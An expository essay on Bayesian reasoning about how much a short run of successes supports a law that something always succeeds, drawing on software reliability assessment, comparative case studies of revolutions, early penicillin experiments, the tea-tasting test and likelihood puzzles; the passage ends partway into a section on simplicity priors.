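Engineers who assess safety-critical software face this problem. A program may have worked every time because it has no faults, or because the inputs that would trigger a fault are rare and have not yet come up. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) describes two approaches. "Statistical" assessors run the program under realistic conditions and estimate its failure rate. "Perfectionists" look for evidence that it has no faults, such as formal proofs, inspections and the record of the people who wrote it.

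Bertolino and Strigini show that a low failure rate can give little reassurance when a system will be used many times. The table takes one case from each of their three examples.

| System | Uses over its lifetime | Failure rate per use | Probability of no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection system of a nuclear plant | 60 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.94 |
| Flight-critical system on all airliners of one type | 3.6 million | 1 in 10 million | 0.70 |
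| Critical system in a car model that sells a million | 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 0.05 |

For the airliners and the cars, it would be more useful to know that the software had a 90% chance of being free from dangerous faults. It would then have at least a 90% chance of never failing dangerously, however many times people used it.

Tests still matter to someone who thinks a program is probably perfect, because they limit how bad it could be if it isn't. Bertolino and Strigini mention the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, which had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission. A single realistic test would have exposed it. They also mention the first version of the Space Shuttle's software, which had a bug with a more than 1 in 100 chance of causing an error at start-up. If the chance were exactly 1 in 100, five tests would miss the bug 95% of the time.

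The remaining difficulty is choosing a prior for the failure rate of a program that does have faults, since few experts have seen enough comparable programs to say how often one will fail. A uniform prior gives a faulty program an average failure rate of one half, so a few successes make a fault seem unlikely and confidence in the program rises quickly. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, call the apparent caution of assuming such a high failure rate "deceptive".

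Strigini and Povyakalo assume only a prior probability that the program has no faults. For a program with faults, they look for the failure rate that makes the final prediction lowest. This rate lies between the extremes, because a faulty program that almost never fails would lower the prediction only slightly, and one that almost always fails would not have passed the tests.

Suppose the prior probability of no faults is one half and the program has worked five times. The failure rate for a faulty program that gives the lowest predicted chance of a hundred more successes is then about 3.6%. A program with that rate has an 83% chance of passing five tests, but less than a 3% chance of surviving a hundred more uses. By Strigini and Povyakalo's formula, the probability that the next hundred uses all succeed could be as low as 0.56, compared with 0.865 under the uniform alternative. About a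 third of the higher figure therefore depends on an assumption about faulty programs that the five successes did not support.

The method gives better results when the record is as long as the period to be predicted. If a fleet of cars has used a system for a year without a failure, and the prior probability of no faults was one half, the probability of another year without a failure is at least 0.83. A cautious estimate of the probability that the program has no faults requires a different worst case, in which a faulty program hardly ever fails. Five successes would then leave that probability almost exactly at its starting value of one half.

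In later work in this tradition, known as conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor can also state how probable it is that the failure rate lies in each of several ranges. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find the most pessimistic prior that agrees with those probabilities. In one example, the goal is 99% confidence that a program will handle its next 46 demands (occasions on which it has to act). With a uniform prior, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough. If the assessor accepts only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges, between about 39,000 and 47,000 are needed, depending on where the ranges begin and end.

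Salako and Muhammad also consider a positive probability that the software has no faults. As the prediction covers more demands, the cautious estimate falls towards the lowest posterior probability of "no faults" that is consistent with the assessor's statements. It would fall to zero if the assessor had ruled out "no faults" from the start.

A single failure disproves any claim of perfection, which Strigini and Povyakalo consider an advantage. When a supposedly faultless product fails, engineers normally withdraw it and correct the fault, which creates a new product with a new prior. They also admit that nobody can be certain that even an old and trusted program has no faults, so they suggest that assessors can replace a failure rate of exactly zero with one very close to it, which they call "quasi-fault-freeness". Over a limited working life, the two give nearly the same predictions.

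### A million simulated processes

The success rate behind a real run of five successes is seldom known, so it is hard to check which prior predicts best. A user of the online forum LessWrong tried to get around this by simulating five trials of each of a million processes, each with its own fixed success rate. Entrants had to predict how often the fifth trial would succeed after each possible number of successes in the first four.

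According to *Results of “Experiment on Bernoulli processes”*, 252,608 of the processes began with four successes, and 224,700 of those (88.95%) succeeded again. Laplace's rule predicts 83.3%, Jeffreys's prior 90%, and Haldane's rule, with half the prior on the law, 97.2%. One entrant, Cleo Nardo, guessed 89.4% without looking at the data. Several others came much closer by using the data, and the experiment's designer later regretted providing so much of it.

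The result depends on the processes the designer chose, so it does not show that Laplace's rule is generally too cautious. One in ten was a fair coin, and one in ten had a rate drawn from the uniform prior. Another one in ten also had a randomly drawn rate, but entered the experiment only if its first three flips passed a filter. The other 70% simulated a frog that starts in the middle of a row of seven lily pads and hops until it leaves the row at one end. The chance of hopping left or right was different on each pad, and each trial recorded the end at which the frog left. If all the processes had been fair coins, a fifth success would have followed four about half the time. If all of them had used rates drawn from the uniform prior, the result would have been close to Laplace's 83.3%. The designer acknowledged that the test depended on how well entrants could predict the designer's choices.

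None of the processes had a rate of exactly 1, but a prior with a point mass there would still have predicted well. Suppose an entrant had put 8.5% on p = 1, 8.5% on p = 0 and the remaining 83% on a uniform spread. Under this prior, the probability of a fifth success after four is about 89%, and the expected share of processes that begin with four successes is 25.1%, close to the actual 25.3%. But a process that begins with four successes also has a 0.34 probability of never failing under this prior, whereas every process in the experiment would eventually have failed. Even a million processes could not reveal this mistake with only five trials each, because many rates close to 1 produce much the same results over five trials as a few rates equal to 1.

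### Is the point mass arbitrary?

Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, objects that the size of Jeffreys's point mass "remains arbitrary and cannot be inferred from data". In his view, Jeffreys solved the arithmetic but only moved the question of what justifies an induction. Five successes cannot settle k, and raising it from 0.01 to 0.50 raises the posterior probability of the law from 0.057 to 0.857.

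But leaving out the point mass is also a choice. It sets k at zero, and no run of successes can raise it from there. Haldane pointed out that with any positive k, the probability of the law approaches 1 as successes accumulate without an exception. If an onlooker thinks there is even a small chance that the guesser cannot miss, she misstates her own opinion by using a smooth prior.

The size of k can also come from data other than the run itself. Etz and Wagenmakers explain that Haldane first used a mixed prior in a problem about the primrose *Primula sinensis*. The plant has twelve pairs of chromosomes of about equal size, so two genes chosen at random lie on different chromosomes 11 times in 12. When they do, their traits form new combinations at a rate of exactly one half. If the genes share a chromosome, the rate can lie anywhere from 0 to one half. Haldane therefore put 11/12 of the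 prior on exactly one half and spread the rest over the lower rates. When 160 out of 400 seedlings showed new combinations, the probability that the rate was exactly one half fell from 0.917 to 0.028.

Bertolino and Strigini ask for similar evidence about software, such as how many of a company's earlier, comparable programs turned out to have no known faults. They found that such statistics were hardly ever available, and thought that even moderate trust in perfection was hard to justify except for extremely simple programs. The equivalent for the guessing game would be the proportion of such games in which the guesser has an infallible method. Nobody has counted this, so 0.01 is a judgment, but an onlooker can defend or revise it by investigating how people cheat at such games.

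Another reason to single out p = 1 is that simple mechanisms often produce rates of exactly 0, one half or 1, while few would produce exactly 0.8437. This supports putting some probability on these special values, but it doesn't determine how much. The probability given to "always" also has to be separate from the probability given to other laws that fit the same five successes, such as "always, until someone moves the kettle".

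Philosophers later found that they could reach a positive probability for general laws without choosing a prior on p directly. Around 1950, Rudolf Carnap rediscovered Johnson's approach, in which predictions depend only on the number of trials and how often each kind of result has occurred. Carnap's system gave every general law a probability of zero, which critics regarded as a defect. In the 1960s and 1970s, Jaakko Hintikka and others let predictions also depend on how many kinds of result had appeared so far. As Wagenmakers and colleagues explain, this weaker assumption allows a positive probability for "all results are of one kind" as long as only one kind has appeared. The person making the prediction still chooses how large that probability is.

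Lee tries to avoid the choice by using a measure of "confidence" based on p-values, which give the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed. The measure assigns complete confidence to a success probability of 1 after any unbroken run, even a run of one, and withdraws it at the first failure. Lee argues that this procedure identifies the right answer in the long run whether or not the law is true. Costa replies that it gives a rule for when to accept a law but no reason to believe it. The guessing game supports Costa's reply. Half of blind guessers get the first round right, and Lee's procedure would then assign complete confidence to the claim that each of them will never miss.

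An onlooker who cannot settle on a value for k can instead work out how large k must be for five successes to make "always" more probable than not. That threshold is 1/7, or about 0.14, if the alternative is a uniform spread of rates, and about 0.49 if the alternative is a fixed rate of 0.99.

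## How the chance rate sets the number of successes needed

Someone planning trials, or deciding how many past cases to study, can work out how many straight successes it would take for "always" to reach a probability of, say, 95%. That number depends on the prior, but much more on the chance rate.

Suppose that only two explanations are possible and that each specifies an exact success rate. "Always" (p = 1) has a prior probability of π. The chance explanation, with a known rate a, has the remaining 1 − π. The number of successes needed follows in three steps:

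1. "Always" gives n straight successes a likelihood of 1, and the chance explanation gives them a likelihood of aⁿ.
2. After the run, the odds of chance against "always" are therefore (1 − π)aⁿ/π.
3. "Always" has a probability of at least 95% when these odds are no higher than 5 to 95, or 1/19.

So the answer is the smallest n for which

(1 − π)aⁿ/π ≤ 1/19

If π and a are both one half, the odds against "always" start even and halve with each success. After four successes they are 1/16, so the probability of "always" is 94%. A fifth success lowers the odds to 1/32 and raises the probability to 97%. The table shows how many straight successes are needed for other priors and chance rates.

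| Prior probability of "always" | a = 0.2 | a = 0.5 | a = 0.8 | a = 0.9 | a = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 11 | 34 | 72 | 751 |
| 0.10 | 4 | 8 | 24 | 49 | 512 |
| 0.50 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 28 | 293 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 75 |

Each success multiplies the odds in favor of "always" by 1/a, where a is the chance rate. This factor is 2 at a chance rate of 0.5 but only 1.11 at 0.9, so with a prior of 0.50 for "always", raising the chance rate from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 23 to the number of successes needed. Lowering the prior from 0.50 to 0.01, with the chance rate at 0.5, adds only six.

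By the same formula, five successes are enough only if the chance rate is below about 0.55 for a prior of 0.50, below 0.36 for a prior of 0.10, and below 0.22 for a prior of 0.01. These figures apply only when the alternative is an exact rate.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

Political scientists face this problem when they study events that have happened only a few times. *Evidence and Inference in the Comparative Case Study* (Dion 1998) applies the calculation to social revolutions and argues that about five cases can be enough to support a claim about what such revolutions require.

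The claim is about a necessary condition, one without which the outcome never occurs. A sufficient condition is one that the outcome always follows. In the guessing game, the kettle is sufficient for a correct guess if the guesser never misses while it is on the shelf. It would be necessary only if she never guessed correctly without it, but a blind guess is right half the time.

Testing the two claims requires different cases. To test whether the kettle is sufficient, an onlooker should collect the rounds played with the kettle in place and count the correct guesses to see whether P(correct | kettle) is 1. To test whether it is necessary, she should collect the correct guesses and check whether the kettle was there each time, that is, whether P(kettle | correct) is 1.

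Dion's main example is Theda Skocpol's *States and Social Revolutions* (1979), a study of the revolutions in France, Russia and China. He reduces its argument to the claim that a social revolution is possible only if the state is in crisis, and admits that this is a caricature. Critics such as the political scientist Barbara Geddes objected that Skocpol had chosen her cases by their outcome, so she would never find a crisis that led to no revolution. Dion replies that this objection is fair against a claim of sufficiency but not against a claim of necessity. If the American crisis of 1876 counts as a crisis of the state, it shows that such crises are not sufficient for revolution. They could still be necessary, because a necessary condition can be present without the outcome following.

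In Dion's model, each revolution is a trial, which counts as a success if a crisis of the state came before it. The chance rate is the probability of finding such a crisis even if revolutions do not require one. Dion sets this rate at one half and gives the claim that revolutions require a crisis a prior probability of one half. Five straight successes are then enough to raise the claim's probability to at least 95%, while Skocpol's three revolutions would raise it to 89%.

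That result depends heavily on a chance rate of one half. If a historian could find a state in crisis 90% of the time, whether or not a revolution followed, the three revolutions would raise the probability only from 50% to 58%. Dion thinks the hardest opponent for Skocpol to answer is someone who believes that a brief search will turn up a state crisis anywhere.

Geddes tested Skocpol's idea by looking for Latin American countries that had lost a war and suffered invasion or a loss of territory. Revolution followed within 20 years in Bolivia but not in seven other cases, which is evidence that such a defeat is not sufficient for revolution. Mexico in 1910 and Nicaragua in 1979 had revolutions without a recent defeat, which is evidence that defeat is not necessary either. Geddes conceded that a broader measure of foreign threat might cover Mexico and Nicaragua, but pointed out that it would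 also cover dozens of countries that had no revolution.

Dion answers that those extra countries are irrelevant to a necessary condition. They cannot refute it, but they do affect the chance rate. If, by the broader measure, most countries face a threat most of the time, finding one before every revolution is roughly what chance would produce. Broadening the definition would remove two exceptions to the condition, but it would also make each confirming case weaker evidence.

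The way researchers find their cases can even raise the chance rate to 1. Skocpol began with China and then took up France while studying political development in western Europe. Dion notes that writers in that field tend to emphasize crises of the state. Someone who finds revolutions by reading about crises will find a crisis before every revolution, whether or not revolutions require one.

In another of Dion's examples, Richard Lebow studied 13 international crises in which one side tested another's commitment, and listed four conditions that deterrence needs to succeed. The conditions were not met in five of the crises, including Munich in 1938 and Berlin in 1948, and deterrence failed in all five. Dion takes this as support for the claim that the conditions are necessary, but Lebow's data contained only crises, which are failures of deterrence, so none of the five cases could have contradicted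 the claim. The chance rate was therefore 1, and five successes at that rate leave the prior unchanged.

Even a well-supported rate of 1 does not show what causes what. Dion gives three examples from American presidential elections:

- Graduation ceremonies precede every election, but they take place every year, so their chance rate is 1 and no number of elections would be evidence that elections need them.
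- Oxygen is present at every election too. It really is necessary, but a run of elections cannot show this, for the same reason.
- Election-night television programs are rare on other nights. A few elections would be strong evidence that the programs always accompany them, but the elections cause the programs.

Dion's advice is to define the condition precisely in advance and to choose cases that differ in as many other ways as possible.

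### Conditions that hold 95% of the time

A single exception refutes a strict necessary condition, so Dion repeated his calculation for conditions present in 95% and 80% of cases. For the 95% condition, the likelihood of a run of n successes is 0.95ⁿ instead of 1, and each success multiplies the odds by 0.95/a. With a prior of one half, the formula gives the following numbers of straight successes needed for 95% confidence.

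| Chance rate a | Condition always holds | Condition holds 95% of the time | Condition holds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 0.7 | 9 | 10 | 23 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 18 | No number is enough |
| 0.9 | 28 | 55 | No number is enough |

At a chance rate of one half, five successes are still enough for the 95% version, though they bring its probability to 96% rather than 97%. The difference becomes large only when the chance rate is close to the rate the researcher hopes to establish. If the chance rate is higher than that rate, as in the bottom right of the table, every further success is evidence against the condition.

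A real record of 55 trials would probably include exceptions, because a condition that holds 95% of the time would produce 55 straight successes only about 6% of the time. The effect of an exception also depends on the chance rate. When a is 0.5, one exception divides the odds by ten, and it takes four more successes to make up for it. When a is 0.9, an exception only halves the odds, but making up for it takes 13 more successes.

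The sociologist Stanley Lieberson rejected the idea of such a condition, calling "almost always necessary" an oxymoron (quoted in Cooper and Glaesser, 2016, *The set theoretic analysis of probabilistic regularities with fsQCA, QCApro and CNA*). He argued that if a condition is sometimes absent when the outcome occurs, it only makes the outcome more or less likely. Charles Ragin had allowed for such exceptions because measurements are imprecise. Lieberson criticized him for offering no way to tell a true law with errors in the data from a tendency that was never a law.

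Cooper and Glaesser think that phrases like "almost necessary" are defensible. They built artificial data sets in which a lottery decided who got scarce university places, so they knew exactly where chance affected the results. They note that different mechanisms can generate the same regularities, which supports Lieberson's complaint. The calculation above does not depend on which phrase is used, because it only compares a high success rate with a chance rate. An exception counts the same whether it came from a lottery or a clerical error.

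### The dispute over small studies

Many comparative studies rely on two methods that the philosopher John Stuart Mill described in 1843. In the method of agreement, researchers look for the one circumstance shared by all cases of an outcome. In the method of difference, they compare a case that has the outcome with one that lacks it, and look for the one circumstance that differs.

Lieberson (1991), in *Small N's and big conclusions*, argued that anyone who applies Mill's methods to a few cases must assume that causes are deterministic, measurements contain no errors, the outcome has only one cause, and causes do not interact. He called these assumptions "heroic" and thought them wrong for most social processes. Savolainen (1994) defended Mill's methods against all four objections in *The Rationality of Drawing Big Conclusions Based on Small Samples*. Some of the objections weaken the evidence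 from five straight successes more than others.

Dion answers the charge of determinism in three ways. First, only research can show whether the social world contains conditions without exceptions. Second, a strict necessary condition leaves room for a good deal of chance, because it limits what can happen but doesn't determine what will. Third, treating a condition as strict encourages researchers to investigate exceptions instead of dismissing them as accidents. His example is the economic historian Robert Fogel, who asked why economic arguments against slavery gained support in the northern United States during a period historians considered prosperous. This is puzzling only if such arguments need hard times to succeed. Fogel investigated and found a "hidden" depression among northern workers.

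The third answer is good advice for making discoveries, but it weakens the evidence for the law. A researcher who searches until they find hard times will find them more often than one who looks once. That raises the chance rate, so the reclassified case should count for less than one that fitted at first.

Measurement error damages Mill's methods more than it damages the Bayesian calculation. Sekhon (2004), in *Quality Meets Quantity*, points out that the methods work by elimination, so one wrongly recorded case can rule out a true cause. Suppose a crisis precedes every revolution, but historians miss it in one case in ten. There is then a 41% chance that at least one of five revolutions will seem to lack a crisis. A Bayesian can include this error in the likelihoods. If historians also wrongly record a crisis in one in ten cases without one, five recorded successes still raise a prior of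 50% to just under 95%, and an apparent exception divides the odds by five rather than reducing them to zero.

Mahoney and Terrie (2007), in *Comparative-Historical Analysis in Contemporary Political Science*, reply that historians who study a few cases in depth try to remove every error from each one. They also argue that these historians want to explain particular events, and that the usual worries about biased samples do not apply if the cases studied are all the cases there are. This is a reasonable defense of a historical explanation. But if there have been only five revolutions, saying that a crisis preceded each one describes those five and does not show whether a sixth would need a crisis.

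The assumption of a single cause is the most serious of Lieberson's four criticisms for short runs. A researcher using the method of agreement usually starts with a list of possible causes and keeps those present in every case. A circumstance that is unrelated to the outcome and present half the time has a 1/32 probability of appearing in all five cases. If the list contains 20 such circumstances and they vary independently, the probability that at least one appears in all five cases is 47%. The formula's answer of five therefore applies only if the researcher named the condition before looking at the cases.

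Interactions matter less for necessity than for sufficiency. In Sekhon's chemical example, permanganate ions and oxalic acid produce carbon dioxide together but not alone. In experiments that use only these two substances, each is necessary, so both are present whenever the gas appears and the method of agreement finds them. But an experimenter who did not notice the acid in the flask each time would take five successful reactions as evidence that permanganate is sufficient.

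Sekhon recommends comparing how often an outcome occurs with and without the supposed cause. Mill gave the example of rain in England, where westerly winds blow about twice as often as easterly ones, so rain that comes twice as often with a westerly wind is no sign of a connection. In Geddes's Latin American data, one defeat in eight led to revolution. Sekhon estimates the rate without a defeat at about one in 18, counting each 20-year period as one case. The data refute a strict law linking defeat to revolution, but they fit the looser claim that defeat makes revolution more likely.

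However, the support is very weak. If one period in 18 brought a revolution regardless of defeat, eight periods with a defeat would still include at least one revolution 37% of the time. Sekhon also warns that weak states may be more likely both to be attacked and to have revolutions, in which case the comparison would not show the effect of defeat.

Mill would have sided with the critics. According to *The strange career of Millian methods in comparative social science* (2025), he objected to any use of his methods in the social sciences, yet they went from little known there in 1970 to standard within a decade. The kind of claim he had in mind is still common. Mahoney and Terrie sampled 107 articles from three comparative politics journals, and more than half treated causes as necessary or sufficient conditions.

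### Do cases without the outcome count?

In Dion's model, countries that had no revolution provide no information about whether revolutions require a crisis. Seawright (2002) disagreed in *Testing for Necessary and/or Sufficient Causation*. He argued that every case in a carefully defined population provides some information, and he proposed an "All Cases Design". In their rejoinder, *Watching Your Posterior*, Braumoeller and Goertz (2002) acknowledged that this was a fundamental critique of their own test as well as Dion's.

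The dispute is a practical version of a puzzle that the philosopher Carl Hempel published in 1945. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A white shoe fits the second statement, so it seems to support the first, as if people could study ravens without looking at any. The usual Bayesian solution is that a white shoe can support the statement, but only very slightly, because so many things are neither black nor ravens that finding one would be no surprise even if some ravens were white.

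"Revolutions require a crisis" also means that a country without a crisis will not have a revolution. A researcher could test this by choosing countries that are not in crisis and checking that they remain free of revolution. If only one such country in 100 would have a revolution even if crises were unnecessary, the chance rate for this test is 0.99. By the sample-size formula, she would then need 293 straight successes to raise her confidence in the claim from 50% to 95%. She needs only five if she chooses revolutions and looks for crises, with a chance rate of one half.

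Cases without a revolution can therefore provide evidence, as Seawright argues, but studying revolutions is far more efficient. Dion's claim that cases without a revolution provide no information assumes that the chance rate is already known. In practice, a historian who wants to know how often a crisis would occur by chance has to look at times and places where no revolution followed.

### Penicillin and other dramatic effects

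Medical researchers sometimes know the chance rate very well before they start. On May 25, 1940, Howard Florey, Norman Heatley and Jim Kent gave eight mice lethal doses of streptococci and injected four of them with penicillin. By the next morning, the four untreated mice were dead and the four treated ones were alive, according to the University of Oxford's *Penicillin*. Henry Harris, a former head of their department, writes in the university's *The Discovery of Penicillin* that nobody thought a statistical analysis necessary.

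The eight mice on their own are less conclusive than this suggests. If penicillin did nothing and four of the eight were going to die anyway, choosing at random which four to treat would put all four deaths in the untreated group one time in 70. Most of the evidence comes from knowing what such a dose normally does. Even if one untreated mouse in ten survived the night, which is generous for a lethal dose, four straight survivals would have a probability of only 1 in 10,000. Someone who had given "penicillin always gets them through the night" a prior of 1%, with chance survival as the only alternative, should then have raised it to 99%. If the infection killed only half of untreated mice overnight, the same four survivals would have raised it only to 14%.

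Semrau, Aidelsburger and Israel (2023) argue in *Common misunderstandings of evidence-based medicine* that a control group cannot improve the evidence when death without treatment is almost certain. (One of them works for ZOLL CMS, a defibrillator company.) The untreated mice were still useful because they confirmed that this batch of bacteria was as deadly as the researchers expected. If the batch had been unusually weak, all eight mice might have lived, and researchers looking only at the four treated mice would have had a false impression of success.

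The experiment gave strong evidence against luck, but it did not show that penicillin always cured the infection. All four treated mice survived the night, and the success rate for lasting recovery was lower. The mice lived for days or weeks, and Harris writes that only some survived for long, one of them for five weeks. Larger experiments confirmed the effect and extended it to other bacteria. Testing more mice could not have shown that the drug was safe in other species. Penicillin is toxic to guinea pigs, and Florey said it would have been "just another chemical curiosity" if it had been toxic to humans too.

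Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, set out a general way to recognize such dramatic effects. They compare the rate of improvement during treatment (the signal) with the rate expected without it (the noise). One of their examples is a child with a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. The child's mother closed the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, which dislodged the bead in less than ten seconds. It had been stuck for perhaps two hours, or 720 periods of ten seconds. Counting half a success for those hours, to avoid dividing by zero, they calculate a rate ratio of

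1/(0.5/720) = 1,440

If the bead was going to come out in one of those 720 periods anyway, the chance of it coming out during the treatment was 1 in 720. A single success is therefore good evidence that the technique works, though not that it always works. Glasziou and colleagues found a series of cases in which it succeeded with 15 of 19 children. They point out that people are more likely to report successes than failures, so the first cases probably exaggerate the effect.

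The comparison is easiest when a condition is stable or steadily getting worse, like a lodged bead or a cataract. It is much harder for migraine or asthma, which come and go, and for colds, which clear up without treatment. If five people take a cold remedy and all recover within two weeks, their recovery is almost no evidence that the remedy works, because the chance rate is close to 1.

Glasziou and colleagues suggest accepting a treatment without a randomized trial only if the probability of the results under chance is below 0.01 and the rate ratio is above 10. The minimum ratio guards against bias, which a small probability does not rule out. For example, the treated patients might have been healthier from the start, but simulations suggest that such a difference would have to be implausibly large to produce a ratio above about 5 to 10.

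The guesser with two cups meets neither condition. The probability of her getting a perfect score by chance was 0.031, and her success rate of 1 is only twice the chance rate of one half. Glasziou and colleagues mention hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene as treatments for which non-randomized studies badly misled doctors. The apparent effects in those studies were also ratios of about two.

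## What makes a hidden cause credible

Two runs with the same length and chance rate can justify different conclusions because the cause that might explain one of them was more credible from the start. The American statistician Leonard Savage illustrated this with three people who each give ten correct answers out of ten. A lady says she can taste whether the milk or the tea went into a cup first, a music expert says he can tell a page of Haydn from a page of Mozart, and a drunken friend says he can call a coin toss. Blind guessing would produce each of these scores one time in 1,024.

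The lady was a real person, Muriel Bristol. According to Lindley's *The Analysis of Experimental Data*, R. A. Fisher made her a cup of tea at the Rothamsted Experimental Station in the 1920s, and she protested when he poured the tea in before the milk. *An In-Class Demonstration of Bayesian Inference*, by van Doorn, Matzke and Wagenmakers, describes Fisher's test of her claim. He used eight cups, and she knew that four had the milk first. Someone guessing at random would pick the right four one time in 70.

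In Savage's version, five correct answers are enough to show the problem. They give each person the same Bayes factor of 32 for perfect skill over blind guessing. The priors in the table are rough guesses.

| Claim | Prior probability | After five correct answers | After ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert can tell the composers apart | 0.90 | 0.997 | 0.9999 |
| The lady can taste the difference | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.991 |
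| The friend can foresee the toss | 1 in a million | 1 in 31,000 | 1 in 980 |

The friend would have to call 20 tosses correctly before foresight became more probable than luck. The lady's figure assumes that her skill is perfect. If her success rate is instead equally likely to be anything from one half to 1, the Bayes factor falls to 10.5, and five correct cups raise the probability that she has skill to only 0.54.

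The priors differ because people know more about how some of these skills could work than about others. Haydn and Mozart wrote in different styles, and musicians spend years learning to hear such differences. Milk might well taste different if hot tea lands on it, though few people have checked. Nobody knows of any way that a person calling a coin in the air could get information about how it will land.

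Wright (2022), in *Introduction to Statistics for Astronomers and Physicists*, asks students to judge three similar cases and reports his own reactions. Ten correct calls left his opinion of a fortune-telling friend essentially unchanged. Ten correctly identified wines reversed his doubts about a friend who said he had become a wine critic, and ten correctly identified composers made him almost certain about a pianist. He stresses that students with other priors would not be wrong to react differently.

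Cook (2008), in *Musicians, Drunks and Oliver Cromwell*, argues that a frequentist, who judges by the data alone, would have to trust the musician and the drunk equally. A reader objected that frequentists can use background knowledge too. If they know that the drunk's success rate cannot exceed some limit, they can cap their estimate there. But a fixed limit gives every higher rate a prior of zero, which no number of correct calls can change. Lindley called the advice to avoid such a prior Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". The rule allows a prior of zero only for what is logically impossible, and foresight is logically possible.

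### Explanations made to fit

People can also invent a hidden cause after they have seen the results. If a guesser is right, wrong, wrong, right and wrong, someone might propose that the five results had to happen in this order. That hypothesis gives the results a likelihood of 1, while blind guessing gives them 1/32, so the Bayes factor is 32. Five straight successes give the same Bayes factor to the hypothesis that the guesser is always right. The physicist Edwin Jaynes called this kind of invented hypothesis a "sure thing", and there is one for each of the 32 possible sequences.

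A "sure thing", a hypothesis under which the observed result was certain, is a problem for anyone who judges hypotheses by their likelihoods alone. Lew (2015), in *The likelihood principle does not entail a 'sure thing'*, recounts that the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1965 rejecting a hypothesis if and only if some rival is much better supported. The statistician George Barnard replied that there is always such a rival, namely "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did".

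Lew answers that likelihoods can only compare values of a parameter within one statistical model. In a model of independent rounds with a fixed success rate p, "right, wrong, wrong, right, wrong" is not a value of p, so the sure thing never enters the comparison. This protects the likelihood principle but does not explain the choice of model. The model includes two deterministic hypotheses, p = 1 and p = 0, and leaves out those for the other 30 sequences, which has the same effect as giving them a prior of zero. *Facts, Values and Quanta* points out that assuming independent tosses with a fixed chance of heads is no more empirical than choosing a prior. Earlier tosses cannot justify the assumption, because any conclusion from them would also need prior assumptions.

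A Bayesian can let all the sure things into the comparison and still keep them harmless:

1. Give determinism a total prior probability of d and spread it evenly, so that each of the 32 sequences gets d/32.
2. Whatever happens, one of the 32 hypotheses gives the results a likelihood of 1, and the other 31 give them 0. Determinism as a whole therefore gives the results a probability of 1/32.
3. A fair chance also gives them 1/32, so the Bayes factor between determinism and chance is 1.

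Belief in the one surviving deterministic hypothesis has grown by a factor of 32, but this gain equals the belief lost by the other 31, so total belief in determinism is still d. The same is true for any sequence of five results. A person who spreads belief in determinism evenly across the hypotheses therefore cannot learn from five straight successes that the guesser had a reliable method.

Determinism regains its advantage if "always succeeds" gets a larger share of d. If that share is w and the other 31 sequences split the rest evenly, the Bayes factor for determinism over a fair chance is 32w after five successes and 32(1 − w)/31 after any other sequence.

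| Share of determinism given to "always succeeds" | Bayes factor after five successes | Bayes factor after any other sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/8 | 4 | 0.90 |
| 1/2 | 16 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 32 | 0 |

The last column shows the trade-off for the larger share. An onlooker who counts five successes as strong evidence for determinism must also count a mixed result as evidence against it. The earlier Bayes factor of 32 for "always" applies to the bottom row.

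### The trick deck

The statistician Richard Royall used an apparent objection to defend the law of likelihood, which measures evidence by the ratio of two likelihoods. In his example, he turns over the top card of a shuffled deck and finds the ace of diamonds. This result would be certain if all 52 cards were aces of diamonds, but it has a probability of 1/52 with a normal deck. Under the law, the card therefore favors the trick deck over the normal one by a factor of 52. Any other card would just as strongly favor a trick deck made up of 52 copies of that card.

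Royall accepted this but argued that the objection confuses evidence with belief. A person can admit that the card is strong evidence for the trick deck and still reasonably think the deck is normal, because the evidence was not strong enough to overcome the prior. The philosopher Deborah Mayo discusses the example in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt (2014)* and thinks it counts against the law. In *Breaking the (Royall) Law! (2014)*, she complains that likelihoodists live too happily "in the face of today's data plundering", which means searching through results for a hypothesis that fits them.

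If a trick deck has 52 copies of one card, and each of the 52 possible trick decks is equally credible, the probability of drawing the ace of diamonds is 1/52 whether the deck is a trick deck or a normal one. The first card shows which trick deck it would have to be, but provides no evidence that it is one. If someone puts the card back, shuffles and draws the ace of diamonds again, the second draw multiplies the odds of a trick deck by 52, because the hypothesis was fixed before that draw.

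How many draws it takes to convince someone depends on where the deck came from. For a sealed deck from a shop, a reasonable prior for a trick deck might be one in a million. The probability would still be one in a million after the first ace of diamonds, but would rise to 0.3% after the third and 88% after the fifth. For a magician's deck with a prior of one in ten, the second ace of diamonds would raise the probability to 85%.

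The guessing game avoids the problem of the first card because "correct" was defined before the first round. In some runs, the outcome that counts is not fixed in advance. Someone who sees five heads and then proposes that the coin always lands the same way up would have proposed the same after five tails. If "always heads" and "always tails" were equally probable beforehand, the Bayes factor for this hypothesis over a fair coin is 16, not 32.

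### Simplicity as a reason

"Always succeeds" is simpler than most of the other sequences, and many writers have treated this as a reason to give it a larger share of the probability. Wrinch and Jeffreys defended the idea in 1921 for the laws of physics. There are infinitely many possible laws, so they cannot all have the same positive probability. But if they can be listed from the simplest up, they can have probabilities such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which are all positive and add up to 1. Jeffreys later suggested scoring the complexity of an equation by adding up its order, its degree and the sizes of its coefficients.

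In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to assign a probability to any sequence of data. In his scheme, a computer receives random binary digits as its program. A given program of L digits comes up with probability (1/2)ᴸ, so each extra digit halves its prior. The probability of a sequence is the sum of these priors over all programs whose output begins with that sequence. A short program can print *success* forever, but an irregular sequence usually needs a program that contains the whole list.

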